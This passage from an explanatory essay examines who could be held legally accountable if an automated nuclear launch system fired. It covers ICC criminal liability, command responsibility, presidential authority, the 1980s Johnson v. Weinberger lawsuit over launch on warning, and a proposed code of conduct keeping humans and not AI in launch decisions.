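A false alarm, the danger that makes automation frightening, is a harder case. Attacking civilians is a war crime whoever started the war, so her mistaken belief that the country was under attack would not excuse it. But she could say that she never expected the system to fire without a real attack. In an earlier invented example, a system left on for a year had a 31% chance of launching by mistake. Accepting that risk would be reckless, but 31% is far from near certainty, so she might escape conviction.

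The designers, who may have retired decades before the launch, are even harder to convict. An engineer who sets a trigger too low has been negligent, and the Statute does not punish negligence in this setting. A person who helps with a crime is usually liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who hopes to prevent war has a different purpose. Planners who deliberately choose a city as a target are easier to convict, because the Statute also covers people who knowingly contribute to a group's criminal plan.

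The supervisor's criminal liability depends on whether doing nothing can be a crime. The governments that negotiated the Statute considered a general article on omissions and dropped it. A supervisor who knew that the alarm was false and deliberately let the countdown run might still be convicted as a contributor, if the judges accepted inaction as a contribution. A supervisor who failed to veto the launch because they were unsure, asleep or cut off, which are the most likely reasons, would almost certainly not be convicted.

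Command responsibility has a lower threshold, but it may not fill the gap because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A machine cannot commit a crime because it has no intent, so after a malfunction there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The rule would apply more readily to a general who discovered that his planners had deliberately targeted civilians and left the plan in place. A military commander can be guilty if she should have known that forces under her control were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop them. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

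| | Intent and knowledge | Command responsibility | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who activates the system | Strong case if the plan targets civilians and the attack is real; weak after a false alarm | Only for crimes by people under her control | Leaving the system on is hard to punish without near certainty of an unlawful launch |
| Designers and planners | Possible for those who chose civilian targets; unlikely for a badly set trigger | Only for those who commanded others | Unlikely |
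| Supervisor who does not veto | Possible if she knew the launch was unlawful | Unlikely, because the machine is not a subordinate | Uncertain, since the Statute has no general rule on omissions |

Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that belong to the International Criminal Court, and France's membership is subject to its declaration about nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not members.

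The Court can nevertheless try anyone for a war crime committed on a member's territory, so a North Korean strike on South Korea or Japan would fall within its jurisdiction. It would still need to arrest the accused. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but he has since visited China, which is not a member and had no obligation to detain him. National courts could also prosecute, though a government is unlikely to try its own sitting leader.

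### When nobody has to carry out the order

With a human in the loop, an unlawful order has to pass through people who can refuse it. Subordinates must disobey manifestly unlawful orders, which Crawford notes always include orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity.

In *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg argue that a pilot or submarine captain can no longer assume that an order is lawful if the supreme commander is known to be unstable, reckless or ill-intentioned. The officer must then, they say, verify that the order is lawful, and should decline to fire if he can't. They accept that this would put him in a very difficult position and probably breach military discipline. They therefore want command arrangements to assure crews that somebody has thoroughly reviewed each order.

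Some of this protection survives automation. Military lawyers can still review the plan in advance, and officers can refuse to install the system or switch it on. But activating a system that may never fire probably feels much less grave than launching a missile, so fewer officers are likely to refuse. Once the system is on, no crew receives an order it could reject. The supervisor's veto is the nearest equivalent, but it requires her to intervene against a process her superiors set up, whereas an officer in the loop can refuse by leaving a key unturned.

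The number of people also matters. Suppose a launch requires five people to act, and each has a 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one refuses and blocks the launch is about 41%. With a single supervisor who is equally likely to object, it is 10%. Real officers share the same training and information, so their decisions would not be independent and the advantage of having five would be smaller.

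Missile crews were arguably always unlikely to refuse a real launch order. The military drills them to act quickly, and they often don't know their targets. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The American system also limits what one refusal can achieve. Five launch centres control a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, and two centres acting together can launch the whole squadron.

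This reply is convincing for retaliation during an apparent attack, because crews would have every reason to believe the order. It is less convincing for an order that arrives without any warning of attack, when a senior officer would have more reason and more time to object. An automated system would be built for the first case, so the check it removed would already be weak. But it would also remove the person who, like Petrov, might doubt the alarm itself, which is probably a greater loss than the chance of a legal objection.

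### The president and the machine

No American statute requires the president to get anyone's agreement before ordering a nuclear strike, and the secretary of defense has no veto. A 1986 essay published by the Federation of American Scientists argued that a president's absolute authority to put the nation at risk fundamentally contradicts limited government. The law review article *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* considers the need to involve Congress, which alone has the power to declare war. Most lawyers accept that a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress, but in a false alarm there would be no attack to repel, and a launch would start a war.

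No court has decided whether the president could hand the launch decision to a machine. A federal statute lets presidents delegate many of their functions, but only to senior officials confirmed by the Senate. Supporters of automation could answer, much as Lowther and McGiffin do, that a machine carrying out the president's standing order involves no delegation. But the software would still have to interpret the attack, which is one of the judgements a country needs a commander-in-chief to make.

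If the president dies, the office passes at once to the vice president or the next person in line, who might not want to retaliate. A machine that launched on the dead president's instructions would pre-empt the successor's decision. An officer with predelegated authority could at least try to find the successor before launching. Congress discouraged automation in section 1638, but only where it involves AI.

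### Johnson v. Weinberger

One American lawsuit asked a court to rule on something close to automated launch. Clifford Johnson, a Londoner who managed computers at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger on 29 February 1984, after the United States deployed cruise missiles near Johnson's home town. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American campaign group, backed him.

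Neumann (1985) published the main part of Johnson's complaint in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an email newsletter. Johnson argued that launch on warning left too little time for competent human judgement and was therefore "essentially autonomous". He said a computer error could start a war that Congress had not declared and the president had not really chosen, so the policy surrendered both Congress's power to declare war and the president's ability to command the armed forces. In a second count, he alleged a breach of the UN Charter's duty to settle disputes peacefully.

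The district court dismissed the case in July 1984, saying it raised political issues that judges were not competent to decide. Johnson appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 10 July 1985. Johnson circulated a transcript of the hearing, *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger*.

His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, limited the claim to retaliatory missiles launched in peacetime and excluded interceptors. One judge asked whether Congress could solve the constitutional problem by approving launch on warning. Brisson said that approval would answer the objection about declaring war, but not the objection that the president had given his power of command to a computer. By her argument, Congress could not make a fully automated retaliatory system constitutional by passing a law.

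The government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the issue was whether courts should rule on launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. A judge told him he had missed Johnson's basic theory, that the country could commit an act of war "without any decision being made by anyone". On that theory, setting up such a system would amount to declaring war in advance. Penrose replied that Congress had approved any such system by funding it, but the judge was not persuaded that funding counted as approval.

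Penrose had a stronger practical argument. A missile launched from a submarine off the coast might hit Washington in three minutes, and under Johnson's theory, the Constitution would stop Congress and the president from building a way to respond. One judge agreed that the ability to respond would be a powerful deterrent.

The judges also pressed Brisson on whether launch on warning existed. She said it was "openly threatened and certainly possible", and later conceded that the complaint might need amending to allege that it was already in place. In November 1985, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The State* (1985). Federal courts decide actual disputes and cannot give advisory opinions.

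Secrecy made the missing evidence almost impossible to supply. The National Security Archive's *The “Launch on Warning” Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) includes a memo by William Odom, a military adviser in Jimmy Carter's White House. Odom wanted to remove the launch-under-attack option from the American war plan because he thought the warning systems were not good enough and the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. His superiors disregarded the advice. The memo doesn't prove the court wrong, since a plan can include an option without there being a policy of using it, but a plaintiff without a security clearance could not have known even that the option was in the plan.

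The Ninth Circuit decided Johnson's second challenge to launch on warning in 1988, in an opinion by Judge Beezer. No American court has held launch on warning unconstitutional.

Courts will hear some cases about nuclear command. In March 1988 the Ninth Circuit accepted a suit over radio towers for a network meant to keep working during a nuclear war, according to ELR's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988). The plaintiffs, who lived near the towers or used the land, sued under an environmental statute. They lost because the judges held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war before building the towers.

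Challenges to the use of force itself have fared worse. Vladeck's *The Supreme Court and the Long-Term Drift of the War Powers* shows that, since the Vietnam War, courts have often avoided such disputes by citing limits on their jurisdiction. Even a completed strike may be beyond review. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a defamation claim over the 1998 American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, according to JURIST's *DC Circuit dismisses suit against US for 1998 executive order to bomb* (2009). The plant's owners objected to what American officials had said to justify the attack, but the judges held that they could not rule on the justification without judging the decision to attack.

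If a president publicly switched on an automated system, as Lowther and McGiffin propose, a plaintiff would no longer have trouble proving that it existed. But judges could still call the case a political question, as the district court did in 1984. The plaintiff would also have to show that the system harmed him more directly than it harmed everyone else.

### Crawford's code of conduct

Since courts are unlikely to intervene, Crawford proposed in March 2026 that states agree on a code of conduct for nuclear command. The first six of its 15 rules mostly restate existing law, while the other nine set out good practice.

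Rule 14, which deals directly with automation, would keep humans "on the decision chain" and bar AI software from deciding to launch. The wording has two gaps. A supervisor with a veto is arguably on the decision chain, and the ban, like section 1638, covers only AI.

Rule 7 closes both gaps. It requires at least two authorised people to agree to any launch, and its commentary advises against using automation or AI in their place. A system that launches unless someone stops it would break the rule whatever its technology, because not objecting is different from agreeing. Read literally, the rule would also end the American president's sole authority to order a launch, since it covers launch decisions as well as the steps that carry them out. The United States might reject the rule for that reason alone.

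Several other rules would help the people in the chain or reduce the pressure to automate:

- Rule 1 asks states to define in advance what they would treat as an armed attack, which would force designers to justify a trigger.
- Rule 4 would involve legal advisers at every stage of a launch decision, and Rule 5 would teach operators their duty to refuse manifestly illegal orders.
- Rule 10 calls for secure hotlines between nuclear states, which could carry a message that a launch was accidental.
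- Rules 11 and 12 would protect a nuclear state's high command and communications from attack. If states believed one another, they would have less reason to fear decapitation.

Crawford prefers a non-binding text because governments have become reluctant to sign security treaties and especially secretive about nuclear command. Her model is the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, under which states give notice of ballistic missile launches and report each year on their missile policies. It has 144 subscribing states, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India.

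The comparison may be too hopeful. Other countries can watch a missile test and check it against the notice, but they can't see whether a launch system is in automatic mode. Rule 15 would create a body to monitor compliance, but that body would depend largely on what governments chose to tell it. Breaking one of the good-practice rules, including Rules 7 and 14, would not in itself violate international law or make a state liable to pay reparation. The code also could not bind a government that stayed out of it, and North Korea has never subscribed to the Hague code.
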